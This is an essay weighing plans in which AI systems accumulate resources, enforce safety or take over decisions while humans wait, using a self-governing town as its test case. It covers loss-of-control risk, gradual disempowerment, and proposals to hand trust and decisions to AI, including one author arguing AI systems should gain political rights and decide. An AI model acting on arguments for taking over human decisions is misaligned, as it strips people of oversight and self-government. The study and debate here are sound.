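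An endowment can pay for shelters and vaccines if they cost a fixed amount each year, but if attackers spend more as they grow richer, defenders must do so too, and the cost compounds. The remaining risk can matter more than a difference in growth. With a growth gap of 1% a year, humans keep at least half of everything for 460 years. With a 1% chance each year of losing everything to an attack, their chance of still having anything falls to half after 69 years.

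Christiano thought that, in an extreme case, people could go into some kind of storage and have their AI revive them later, though most would be very unhappy about it. This would protect someone who values only outcomes from most of the danger, but it would not help residents who want to govern their town now, because they cannot do so from storage.

Persuasion creates a similar difficulty. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a certain person wants, a rival can redirect the AI by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to fewer others, but most would find this a serious loss. It would be especially serious for a town meeting, because residents who cannot change one another's minds are only counting votes. Carlsmith adds that some values may be easier than others to persuade people of, whether or not they are better.

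### What the town, the village and the mathematicians would pay

A self-governing town is at a competitive disadvantage mostly because it decides slowly and is exposed to persuasion. Its meetings take up little besides the residents' evenings. If they decide only about the town's own water, roads and school, they delay very little of the world's investment. The disadvantage grows steeply if the residents also want a say in how AI systems invest on their behalf. They may also forbid some profitable projects, such as a factory beside the river, and lose the income.

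The fishing village mainly gives up resources to keep its values. Building boats by hand takes more labor than building them by machine, and the village keeps a stretch of coast that somebody else could use more profitably. These costs need not grow with the world economy, so an endowment could cover them. The villagers also have to be present, since parents living in a shelter apart from their children cannot pass on a language to them. Slow decisions do them very little harm, because nobody else is waiting to learn how they will build the next boat. But if they have to live by selling fish in competition with automated fleets, their refusal to use machines lowers their income every year.

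Human mathematics creates the smallest competitive disadvantage if mathematicians only want to go on doing it. They need salaries, students and time, but AI systems can meanwhile prove theorems for everyone who has a use for them. The disadvantage would be much larger if people refused to use a theorem until a human had found or understood the proof, because a rival would use it immediately. The faster the economy moved, the more they would lose by waiting. Mathematicians can avoid most of this disadvantage by giving up the wish to be first.

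### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai thought Christiano's account of the one-time advantage was "too glib". He argued that people might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long term much more weight, and by then even a single loss could have deprived them of much of the universe's potential value. Christiano agreed that people might neglect the long-term future. He was particularly concerned that they would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

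People could also make the opposite mistake. They might give up governing themselves to invest more, and later conclude that self-government mattered more than they had thought. By then, no amount of resources could bring back the years they had spent without it.

Wei Dai also warned that the advantage might recur, because people's values may not be consistent over time. Someone might resolve each January to spend most of their wealth that year and invest the rest permanently, then make the same resolution the following January. If humans kept only a tenth of their resources each time, their lead would fall from 99 to 9.9 and then to just under 1, so two such decisions would be enough for the AI to catch up. An endowment would prevent this only if people could not spend the principal.

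The longest argument was about control. An AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that works out the user's real goals and pursues them directly, especially when unaligned AIs are ready to exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that the user and the AI could both understand this argument. If the user expected other agents' resources to be more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering the same resources.

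Wei Dai replied with an example from chess. A person playing against a superhuman AI can see that it is taking better positions without knowing how to do the same. The only remedy is to hand every move to another AI that plays directly to win, regardless of how the person would prefer to win. Nobody in the discussion answered this example, which is a serious difficulty for anyone whose values are about how to play. Someone who wants to play the game, and not just win the prize, has to accept playing a weaker game or find an opponent who will agree to limits.

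Wei Dai also objected that some very important decisions may have to be made early, before much computing has taken place, because what people and AIs learn along the way could affect how they bargain with other civilizations. In that case, people could not safely let AI systems compete for centuries before deciding anything. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought that most of what the AIs learned, such as better ways to cool computers, would be harmless, but that studying the bargaining itself would affect it.

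### Taxing savers, or stopping them

Christiano suggested that a majority could reduce the AI's advantage by taxing savers. If humans spend half their returns, a 50% tax on the AI's returns makes both sides grow at the same rate, and the humans keep their 99% share. A minimum spending rule would have a similar effect. US law requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell discusses extending such a rule to individuals so that the most determined savers cannot outgrow everyone else.

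The tax works only if savers cannot escape it, and fast growth makes escape easier. Trammell describes an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all new investment into the other country. With returns of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. With returns of 100%, this takes a year. Countries would therefore have to set the tax together, but one that stayed out might attract enough capital to outgrow the others and threaten any that tried to punish it.

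Humans with 99% of the world's resources might also shut down an unaligned AI instead of competing with it, or act together against anyone who used methods they had ruled out. Slow decisions, scruples and spending would then no longer put them at a disadvantage, since nobody would be left to overtake them. Binder doubts that such restraint would last among countries, because any country that allowed full automation would be vastly richer within a few years, and some country would allow it.

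Carlsmith favors limiting some kinds of competition but finds the prospect frightening. Whoever enforced the limits would need great foresight and power, and might use that power to impose a tyranny or to prevent anything from changing. If residents supported such an authority to protect their town meeting, it might make the decisions they had wanted to make themselves. Stopping neighbors who merely saved more would also be much harder to justify than stopping an AI with goals that no human shares.

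A majority that intended to act would have to act early. With the growth gap that Binder's figures imply, humans would still hold nine-tenths of the world's resources after almost nine years, but only half about eight years after that.

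## What waiting costs the people who live through it

An accumulation period of thirty years would take up most of an adult life, and many people would die before it ended. About 63.6 million people will die in 2026, out of a world population of 8.3 billion, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), which uses UN projections. At that rate, about 318 million people would die during a five-year wait. Roughly 300 million of them are alive today, and the rest would be babies born after the wait began.

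About 2.2 billion people alive today, more than a quarter of the total, would die during a thirty-year wait. This estimate assumes that women go on having about 132 million babies a year, which would bring 4 billion births over the thirty years. Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100* gives the UN's projection of 9.85 billion people in 2055, only about 1.6 billion more than now. The difference between births and population growth is 2.4 billion deaths. Perhaps 200 million of these would be people born during the wait, since nearly 5 million children under five die each year, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024).

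After a hundred years, anyone alive today who survived would be at least 100 years old. About 672,000 people are that old now. Even a hundred times as many would be less than 1% of today's population.

These figures assume medicine improves at its usual pace. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that superintelligent AI could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The last column of the table applies that death rate from the first day of the wait.

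| Length of wait | Deaths among people alive today, on UN projections | Deaths at the rate of a healthy 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | About 300 million | About 30 million |
| 30 years | About 2.2 billion | About 180 million |
| 100 years | Nearly all 8.3 billion | About 570 million |

What people lose by waiting depends on what they are waiting for. If they delay building the most powerful AI, they go on governing their towns but die at about the usual rate. Bostrom expects weaker AI systems to save few lives at first, because new medicines need long trials and then have to reach patients. If people build the AI and hand over to it for an accumulation period, they may live far longer, but they have less part in running things because AI systems make many of the decisions.

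### What the survivors would miss

About 2.9 billion people are now between 35 and 64. If they expected to retire at 65, a thirty-year handover starting today would take up the rest of their working lives. AI systems could replace their income, treat their illnesses and protect them from war. A forty-year-old surgeon could keep her salary and practice on anatomical models, but AI systems would treat the patients. Someone who disliked the job would welcome this arrangement.

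Institutions and communities are harder to replace, because people make them with particular neighbors at a particular time. Parents who want to found a school want it for the children they have now, and in thirty years some of the neighbors who would have helped will have died or moved away.

Longer lives would make the loss smaller as a share of the years people have left, though this would be little comfort to the parents who wanted the school. Thirty years is three-quarters of the time left to a person who expects to live another forty, and about 2% for someone who expects another 1,400.

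By the end of the thirty-year handover, about 38% of the world's people would have been born during it. Nobody under 48 would have taken part in self-government as an adult, except on any matters people had kept for themselves.

### Ordinary life in the meantime

People might keep much of their present way of life while they wait. Christiano expects explosive economic growth and technology close to its limits within 50 to 100 years, but also expects many people alive today to keep living in ways they would recognize. They would use new technology to end hunger and disease and to reduce the causes of conflict. They would be slow to alter their own minds, even once they could become much smarter, and would shield themselves from developments they could not understand. They would live this way because they still had to work out what the future should be, and they trust gradual moral change most.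 Christiano does not claim that this is the most enjoyable life available.

This satisfies many process-dependent values without any handback. Parents in the fishing village could go on speaking their language to their children and teaching them to build boats. Mathematicians could meet, argue and train students, though AI systems would reach many results first. Congregations, families and friendships would continue. People would also still reach their own conclusions about what is worth having, which matters most to some of them.

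The town meeting fits the plan less well, because a vote on a road combines deliberation, which people would keep, with competition, which AI systems would handle. Residents are arguing about what kind of place they want to live in while also choosing infrastructure that affects how fast the local economy grows. The plan could let residents vote on roads that make little difference to the wider competition, but somebody would have to decide which roads those are.

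Residents might also find that their decisions mattered less. In the ideal version of Christiano's plan, people's resources do not depend on how well they deliberate, so a town that reasoned badly would still receive its share. Christiano found this attractive but also frightening, because competition now punishes some kinds of foolishness. One suggestion was to keep safe forms of competition, such as states trying to be good places to live. A badly run town could then lose residents, so the meeting's decisions would have real consequences. Another was to impose temporary paternalistic restrictions and relax them once people had shown a fairly high level of competence.

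### "Not ready yet"

Colonial governments made a similar offer. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for over thirty years, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was a legitimate way to govern peoples he called barbarians, as long as the ruler aimed to improve them and succeeded. He thought liberty was of no use to people until they could improve through free and equal discussion.

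After the First World War, the League of Nations turned this idea into an international system. Its Covenant described the inhabitants of certain former German and Ottoman territories as not yet able to stand by themselves, and the League gave Britain, France and other powers mandates to govern them. These powers had to report each year to a commission in Geneva. After the Second World War, the United Nations replaced most of the remaining mandates with trusteeships, whose stated goals included self-government or independence.

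How long people waited for independence depended a great deal on whether a date had been set. The UN put Somalia under Italian administration in 1950 for a term of ten years, and Somalia became independent on time in 1960. South Africa's mandate over South West Africa, now Namibia, had no end date. South Africa refused to convert the mandate into a trusteeship, and the territory became independent only in 1990.

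In December 1960 the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, also known as Resolution 1514, rejected readiness as a condition for independence. It said that a people's lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence", and called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of dependent territories, without conditions. No country voted against it, but nine abstained, including Britain, France and the United States.

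The members knew that a sudden transfer of power could go badly. The Congo had become independent that June with only a handful of university graduates, and its army mutinied within days. But Belgium had ruled the Congo for half a century and decided who went to university. A ruler who judges whether people are ready to govern themselves also controls much of what would make them ready, and has little reason to prepare them quickly.

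The same difficulty could arise under an AI administrator. People learn to govern largely by governing, so the residents would get worse at it while the administrator got better. Each comparison of their abilities would then favor extending the arrangement. Residents who died before it ended would gain nothing from its end, just as independence in 1990 did nothing for a Namibian who had died in 1970.

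The analogy fails in other ways, because much of what made colonial rule wrong would be missing. Colonial powers wanted land, minerals and labor, and the General Assembly condemned "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation". An aligned AI would have no rival interest in what it governed. It would also hand back control when people asked, which no colonial governor did merely because the governed wished it. And since all humans would be its wards, the arrangement would not mark one people as inferior to another.

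These differences hold only if the AI is aligned with the people it governs. An AI that obeys a company or a foreign government is aligned in Christiano's sense, because it does what its operator wants. The operator would then be a human trustee for everyone else, with interests of its own, and the colonial comparison would be close.

The reason for waiting also differs. Mill said that certain peoples were too backward, while supporters of secure-first plans say that the world is too dangerous. It may be easier to agree that a danger has passed than that a people has matured. However, Bostrom, writing about delays in launching AI, describes how a wait can go on indefinitely even when everyone means to end it. When the date arrives, people think "not today" and set a new one, like a swimmer putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge are always at an age when another few decades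 of delay suits them. Bostrom thought that competition would usually prevent indefinite delay, but worried about cases where a single actor or an international body controlled the timing. A secure-first plan that succeeded in ending dangerous competition could leave the world in that position.

### The case for a short wait

Even a brief wait might save an enormous number of people. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. In one scenario, the laboratory advances at full speed from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything. This takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that humans permanently lose control.

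The alternative is to spend the first year on safety research and then follow the same path a year late. The laboratory's computing power quadruples during that year, so it can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The risk falls to 8%. This example illustrates how such a delay could work, but it is weak evidence of how much it would help, because the numbers rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

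If losing control of AI killed even one person in ten, cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would save about 560 million lives on average. By comparison, about 64 million people die in an ordinary year, and faster AI would have saved only some of them. The town's residents also continue to govern themselves during the year's delay, while the researchers work.

A long handover after the delay is harder to justify. Suppose that each year of self-government counts equally and that losing control would end it for good. A thirty-year handover that removed the remaining 8% risk would be worth it only to people who otherwise expected more than 375 years of self-government, since 8% of 375 is 30. For a five-year handover that removed the same risk, they would need to expect only about 63 years. By this measure, the town as an institution might gain from the thirty-year handover, but its present residents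 would lose unless medicine greatly extended their lives.

Bostrom asks how long people now alive should delay superintelligence if they want to live as long as possible on average. With 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, launching at once beats never launching unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds about 97%. But people can also wait for the risk to fall. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is then

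*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. People should wait as long as a year of safety work lowers the risk by more than the year's ordinary deaths cost them. With a 20% risk that falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about three years. With a 50% risk it is about seven. In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, and the best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years.

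The main reason to hurry in Bostrom's models is that people are dying, so he would accept much longer delays if death rates were about to fall sharply anyway. A count of life-years would therefore give little reason to return control during a handover with excellent medicine. They also include a weight for quality of life, which a loss of self-government could lower, but someone would have to add that effect to the models.

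People alive today also disagree about what their interests require. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) favors faster progress because of the medicine and prosperity it could bring to billions of living people. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65 and calls the push for acceleration abhorrent. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. An eighty-year-old resident who loves the town meeting might still give up her vote there for a cure.

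### Agreeing to wait

If she does so freely, it is hard to see how anyone else could complain on her behalf. A town might likewise vote to let an AI system run its affairs for five years, while keeping the right to dismiss it. The vote would be an act of self-government, and residents who cared about authorship could regard the system as their own choice, much like a town manager they had hired. They would still miss five years of making decisions, but they would have given those decisions up voluntarily.

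There is some evidence that people would agree to a delay. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute, which found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But supporting a delay doesn't mean agreeing to a handover, since someone could easily want to postpone superintelligence because they want people to stay in charge.

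Agreement to a handover would also be less free if refusing meant falling behind. A town that expects its rivals to overtake it may vote for an AI administrator because it has little real choice. Residents who voted against would lose their part in self-government without agreeing to it. Minorities in every election also have to accept a result they voted against, but they can usually try again at the next one.

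A fixed term would help with that, and with the habit of putting off the end. If the administrator's powers expired after five years unless the residents renewed them, inaction would return control to the town. After six renewals, though, many voters would have grown up under the administrator and never seen the town run any other way.

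## The long reflection and other plans to make the world safe first

Christiano's plan lets people think while AI systems compete on their behalf, whereas under the long reflection people would remove the danger before they start thinking. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. People then spend a long time working out what is worth doing. They wait until after this reflection to try to achieve humanity's full potential, for example by settling other galaxies.

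Ord suggested that the middle stage might take centuries or more. In interviews that MichaelA gathered in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill gave longer figures, including 10,000 years, with perhaps 10 billion people debating what is valuable, and a million years. MacAskill compared this to thinking before choosing a career. If civilization lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to seven hours of an 80-year life, and a million years to a month.

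MacAskill wanted people to settle as little as possible beforehand. He said it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that AI systems supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people make the judgments. Decisions might pass to AI gradually, over a very long time.

In these interviews, AI systems might already be running the economy. But in 2026 Ord wrote that he had meant the long reflection to come before superintelligent AI, and that he thought MacAskill had too. In Ord's version, people put off building superintelligence and use narrower tools, such as programs that prove theorems. The town meeting and the fishing village could then carry on much as before. If AI systems run the economy, the long reflection looks more like Christiano's accumulation period, and the town may no longer be making many of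 its own decisions when the reflection begins.

### Viatopia and a faster reflection

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia. He compares viatopia to a waystation on higher ground, where lost travelers who don't know where they should end up can get a better view. He defines it precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 50% chance of that outcome and a 50% chance of a future worth nothing would just qualify.

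The definition of viatopia does not require self-government. A world run by AI administrators could be a viatopia, unless their rule made the resulting history much less valuable. MacAskill does want a viatopia to keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and organize debate so that better arguments win. Wei Dai replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Whoever organized the debate would therefore have some power over its conclusions.

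MacAskill also thinks the reflection need not last long in calendar time, because superintelligence could do the thinking quickly. Ten billion people debating for 10,000 years would put in 100 trillion person-years. AI systems doing the work of 10 trillion people could match that in ten years.

The time saved comes from having AI systems do most of the reflecting, since people would still read, argue and change their minds at the usual speed. As with mathematics, those who want humanity to work out the answer for itself would have to accept a slower reflection or settle for checking the AI's work.

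### Whether safety can come first

Ord's order seems sensible, since people must survive in order to reflect, but Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could eliminate the gravest risks before making consequential decisions. To rule out engineered plagues for good, for example, governments would have to decide who may inspect laboratories, what happens to a country that refuses, and who will command the inspectors in a hundred years. These decisions would shape politics for generations, and governments would have to make them before the reflection meant to guide them.

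The economist Robin Hanson (2021) argued in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that many small, ordinary choices also add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more coordination than preventing a nuclear war. Hanson thought that much coordination would amount to a world government.

In the discussion under Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord replied that this attacks a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill had proposed blocking every new technology or choice. They wanted to delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people could show that the risk was low or unavoidable. Ord also accepted that the strict order of stages was a simplification. He thought humanity should deal with immediate dangers and build good defenses before starting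 the reflection, but would keep finding hidden dangers after that. He expected most of them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid.

The reply removes much of the need for a world government, but it does not address the small changes. A village can lose its language because each family finds another one more useful, without anybody taking a radical step. Hanson may not regard such losses as a reason to intervene. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* suggests that the disagreement is about values, since Hanson has little wish to steer the distant future toward what people care about now.

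### Keeping the period stable

Even a modest version needs somebody to enforce the delay. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill worries that one culture might conquer the others during the reflection, and suggests that international rules might have to stop any single country from becoming too populous. Officials would then have to turn migrants away or limit births. People would be living under somebody's answers to very contentious questions about migration and reproduction during the centuries they had set aside for deciding how to live.

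Ord would avoid setting up a formal structure for the reflection, partly because a bad one could trap everybody in it. He points out that philosophy has made progress over the past three thousand years without one. MacAskill mentions Nozick's proposal for a "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, people may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on another. An authority that enforced only those rules would leave the town in charge of its water, roads and school.

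How well this reply works depends on what the authority has to prevent. If building a dangerous AI system takes a huge data center, inspectors only need to watch a few hundred buildings. But if it eventually takes only a computer in somebody's garage, they may have to watch everyone, and the same ban would interfere much more with self-government.

### Reflection without consequences

People might also think less well if little depended on their conclusions. Hunters who misunderstand their prey go hungry, and firms that misunderstand their customers lose money. Without war, economic growth or new places to settle, ideas might spread mainly because they are enjoyable, flattering or risky to question. If total wealth stopped growing, one group could become richer only at another's expense, so people would have more reason to use moral arguments against each other.

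Critics who make this argument cite Japan, which they say made no great advance while it cut itself off from most of the world for over two centuries. But Japan had a lively popular theater and an original school of mathematics in that period, which weakens the example. People also learn little about ethics from war. It rewards them for understanding metals and logistics, but a cruel army with better supplies usually beats a kind one.

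Stocker makes the narrower point that moral philosophy may have to take place within real situations rather than in the abstract. Ord mostly accepts this in his account of the long reflection. He sees the reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved people's morals. People would go on marrying, voting and running businesses. MacAskill would also like fairly free migration, because where people choose to move is some evidence of which societies are better. A population limit would suppress that evidence just when a country had become most attractive.

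If Stocker is right, self-government is useful during the wait because people learn from the results of their decisions. Residents who vote for a cheap road have to drive on it, and those who close a school see what happens to the children. If an administrator decided for them, they could hold the same debate but would learn much less from it. This is a reason to leave people with decisions that have real consequences, but it doesn't support a race for growth.

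### Thinking for oneself

People may have to do some reflection themselves. One commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* notes that everything people learn affects how they understand what they learn next, so slight variations in a process of reflection could lead to very different values. Another doubts that people already have complete values to be discovered. In unfamiliar situations, people partly construct their values by choosing how to extend the ones they have. If so, an AI system asked what the residents would ultimately want might find several answers, and only the residents' own choice could decide between them.

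In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes the opposing view that people already have a reason to pursue any goal they would pursue after reflecting well. Similarly, someone about to drink poison unknowingly has a reason to put down the glass, even if somebody else did the chemical analysis. Bentham's Bulldog also expects people to ignore unwelcome moral advice, and thinks most would probably not care much if a superintelligent AI told them that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously.

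The argument works best where there is a correct answer. Whether the glass contains poison doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and the suffering of animals may be a similar case. But a good town can be quiet or busy, devout or secular. If several answers are acceptable, an AI system that picks one for the residents takes away their choice without saving them from a mistake. MacAskill's arrangement, in which AI systems offer arguments and people judge them, suits both kinds of question, though it is slow and people may judge badly.

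### Whether people could still decide afterward

Every plan of this kind assumes that people will be able to act on their conclusions. Lukas Gloor, whose essay MichaelA quotes, thinks supporters rely too heavily on this assumption. If careful and compassionate people control the future after a long reflection, most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided. Gloor worries more about futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control.

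*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that could happen without any AI system plotting to seize power. People influence economies, governments and cultures deliberately, through votes, strikes and purchases, but also simply because these systems need them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Most people have money because firms need their work, and that money gives firms a reason to make what people want.

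Governments also rely on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can give its citizens less attention. In culture, beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems wrote, spread and increasingly consumed the stories and arguments, a belief could flourish even if it did people great harm.

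Trying to repair one of these systems can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody a generous income. People can buy what they need again, but they now depend on the government, which no longer depends on their work or taxes. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, so managers who dislike giving up human control may go along with it.

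Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures remain marginal within modern states even though many of their artists are producing remarkable work and reaching wider audiences. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems have more profitable uses for them. Under relative disempowerment, a town could lose self-government well before its water supply got worse.

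This is a problem for the plan to gather resources first. While people accumulate resources, they stop doing much of the work that made others take notice of them. By the end, they hold a legal claim to vast wealth, which is worth something only if the institutions of the time honor it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, imagined a small number of "legacy humans" who formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but neither produce anything nor decide what happens in it. They might resemble kings who own everything on paper and end up as figureheads. Duvenaud thought others might still respect their property, since keeping people alive would be very cheap.

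Tom Davidson of Forethought answers much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if nobody earns wages, some people will own the machines and receive the income, and aligned AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money will still influence culture through what they buy. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let competition take away their power while truthful AI advisers warned them about it. At worst, they could wait out the struggle in a bunker and then take control of what their AI systems had gained. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

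This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it is much weaker when applied to the town. If a few dozen owners and officials keep the right to decide, nearly everybody else has lost it, and Davidson agrees that AI could concentrate power in this way. A secure-first plan would then keep the universe's resources in human hands without giving most people any say over them.

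Davidson also replies that people can respond as problems appear, because the process is gradual. Later papers disagree about whether they would. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that rush from one visible emergency to the next while people's role in the economy slowly shrinks. But Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking may strike, form parties or sabotage machines. They may even act before it shrinks, much as depositors empty a sound bank because they expect it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and serious conflict rather than the smooth decline others expect. This makes permanent disempowerment less certain, but also makes a calm period of reflection harder to imagine.

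The change may begin before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams work faster or more cheaply, they could drive out people working without AI, even if the teams' work fits human values less well.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. If the residents of a town miss five elections, they can recover their influence in the sixth, provided that it counts. But if the town still holds elections and the winners cannot change anything, the residents keep formal authority that they cannot use.

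### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a trust-handoff, AI systems could seriously harm their users if they chose to, and the users rely on them not to. In a decision-handoff, the systems make the decisions in practice, even if a person formally approves them. Kokotajlo's example is a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

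A secure-first plan needs a lot of trust-handoff, because AI systems strong enough to defend people against every rival could probably also overpower the people they defend. It needs less decision-handoff, because the residents could keep running their town while AI systems protected them without interfering. Some would dislike depending on that restraint, but they would still be making the decisions. Kokotajlo finds it hard to picture large decision-handoff without trust-handoff, because someone would have to supervise the deciding systems well enough to prevent a takeover.

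Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect powerful people to trust AI too early, while the danger is still high, and to hand decisions over to it too late, when human approval mostly slows things down. Even then, residents who value self-government would have a reason to keep some decisions for themselves.

The categories are hard to apply in borderline cases. One commenter asks whether a president who decides everything on the basis of an AI's briefings has handed over decisions without appearing to. Another points out that workers could take a company from its shareholders if they all acted together, yet nobody says that the shareholders have handed over trust. The second commenter would rather ask how much oversight there is, and whether one AI system holds power or many competing systems do.

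*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* assumes that people have handed over both trust and decisions to AI systems, and lists reasons why the systems might return them. The systems might conclude that the handoff was a mistake, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it. They might finish a limited task, such as ending the most acute dangers or preventing a coup. They might be unable to go further without becoming more capable than is safe. Or they might discover that they were misaligned, and be honest enough to step aside. On this view, a return is likely enough that people should not dismantle their own institutions in the meantime.

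The residents have good reason to take this advice. If the council, the electoral roll and the meeting hall still exist, an AI administrator can return control in a week, and the residents can ask for it without first agreeing on a new constitution. They give up little by keeping these institutions. Following the advice does not guarantee that anyone will return control, though, and intact institutions are of limited use if people have forgotten how to run them.

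Bentham's Bulldog would rather the handoff came last, after long testing, and only to AI systems that reflect well on moral questions. He compares it to electing representatives. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and people might be unable to dismiss AI systems that had political rights, as he suggests they should, and vastly outnumbered them. He answers that if the systems are conscious, denying them those rights would disenfranchise far more minds than it protected. He also proposes that humans might keep the solar system while AI systems decide what to do with more distant resources. That would satisfy most residents of the town, because they have never wanted to control anything so far away.

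### Delay with and without self-government

Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* offers a reason for delay that has little to do with hostile AI. He thinks people are too flawed to build superintelligence, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, overestimate their skill at both, compete for status and are easy to manipulate. More time to think would not be enough, because people would also have to change. He hopes they can, since humanity has somehow made moral progress over a very long time. The task is to preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and to prevent any human or AI from gaining the power to end it permanently.

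If all humans are unready, as Wei Dai argues, no group of them is fit to act as guardian for the rest or to build an AI guardian. Colonial trustees also said that people were not ready, but used this to justify governing them. Ord largely agrees with Wei Dai and would like the process to last thousands of years. They differ about the order, because Wei Dai thinks humanity can become secure only once most of the correction is complete. Until then, people might lose their way or stop early out of overconfidence. One commenter asked how anybody would know when humans were safe, and suspected that the answer was never.

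A delay of this sort could leave the town meeting unchanged. One can therefore test whether an objection to waiting is about the loss of self-government or about delay itself by imagining an equally long wait in which people go on governing themselves. People would still die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, small choices would still add up to changes nobody could reverse, and somebody would still have to stop people from building dangerous machines. These objections apply to any delay, and a person who finds them convincing should want a short one whoever is in charge.

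Other objections are much weaker in the imagined case. Residents who run their own town learn from their mistakes, take part in working out what they value, and don't have to ask an administrator to give back control. Gradual disempowerment also becomes less likely, provided that the delay limits how far existing AI systems replace people at work and in government, which a pause on superintelligence alone would not ensure.

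Such a delay depends on rivals agreeing to it. Kokotajlo and his coauthors propose a way to delay superintelligence in *AI 2040: Plan A*. If countries can enforce an agreement with inspectors and treaties, people can keep governing themselves while they wait. If enforcement requires an AI system powerful enough to overrule every government, the delay itself involves a large trust-handoff, and people can govern themselves only in the matters the system leaves to them.

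## Can people govern themselves through AI proxies?

A town that argues about its budget for six months can fall behind faster rivals, but if it hands the budget to an AI administrator, it stops governing itself. Residents might avoid both problems by using AI proxies, which are AI systems that each speak, bargain or vote in a particular person's name. If every resident had one, the town could vote within seconds and still count each resident's view once.

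*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) describes a simple version for whole countries. Every citizen gets an AI agent that reflects their opinions and priorities, and the agents vote on every proposed law. Citizens decide how much freedom to give their agents and when to step in. Lavi sees this as a return to direct democracy, which is unworkable in large societies because nobody has time to form an opinion on every bill.

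The philosophical question is easier to see if we ignore the mistakes that real proxies make. Suppose Ana's proxy always votes exactly as she would have. She spends the evening in her garden, and the town adopts the same budget it would have if she had been in the hall, much as if she had used Nozick's result machine. Whether Ana has taken part in governing depends on why self-government matters. Philosophers have defended it as a way to reach good decisions, to give everyone equal standing, to keep control over those who rule, and to form citizens.

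### The same outcome

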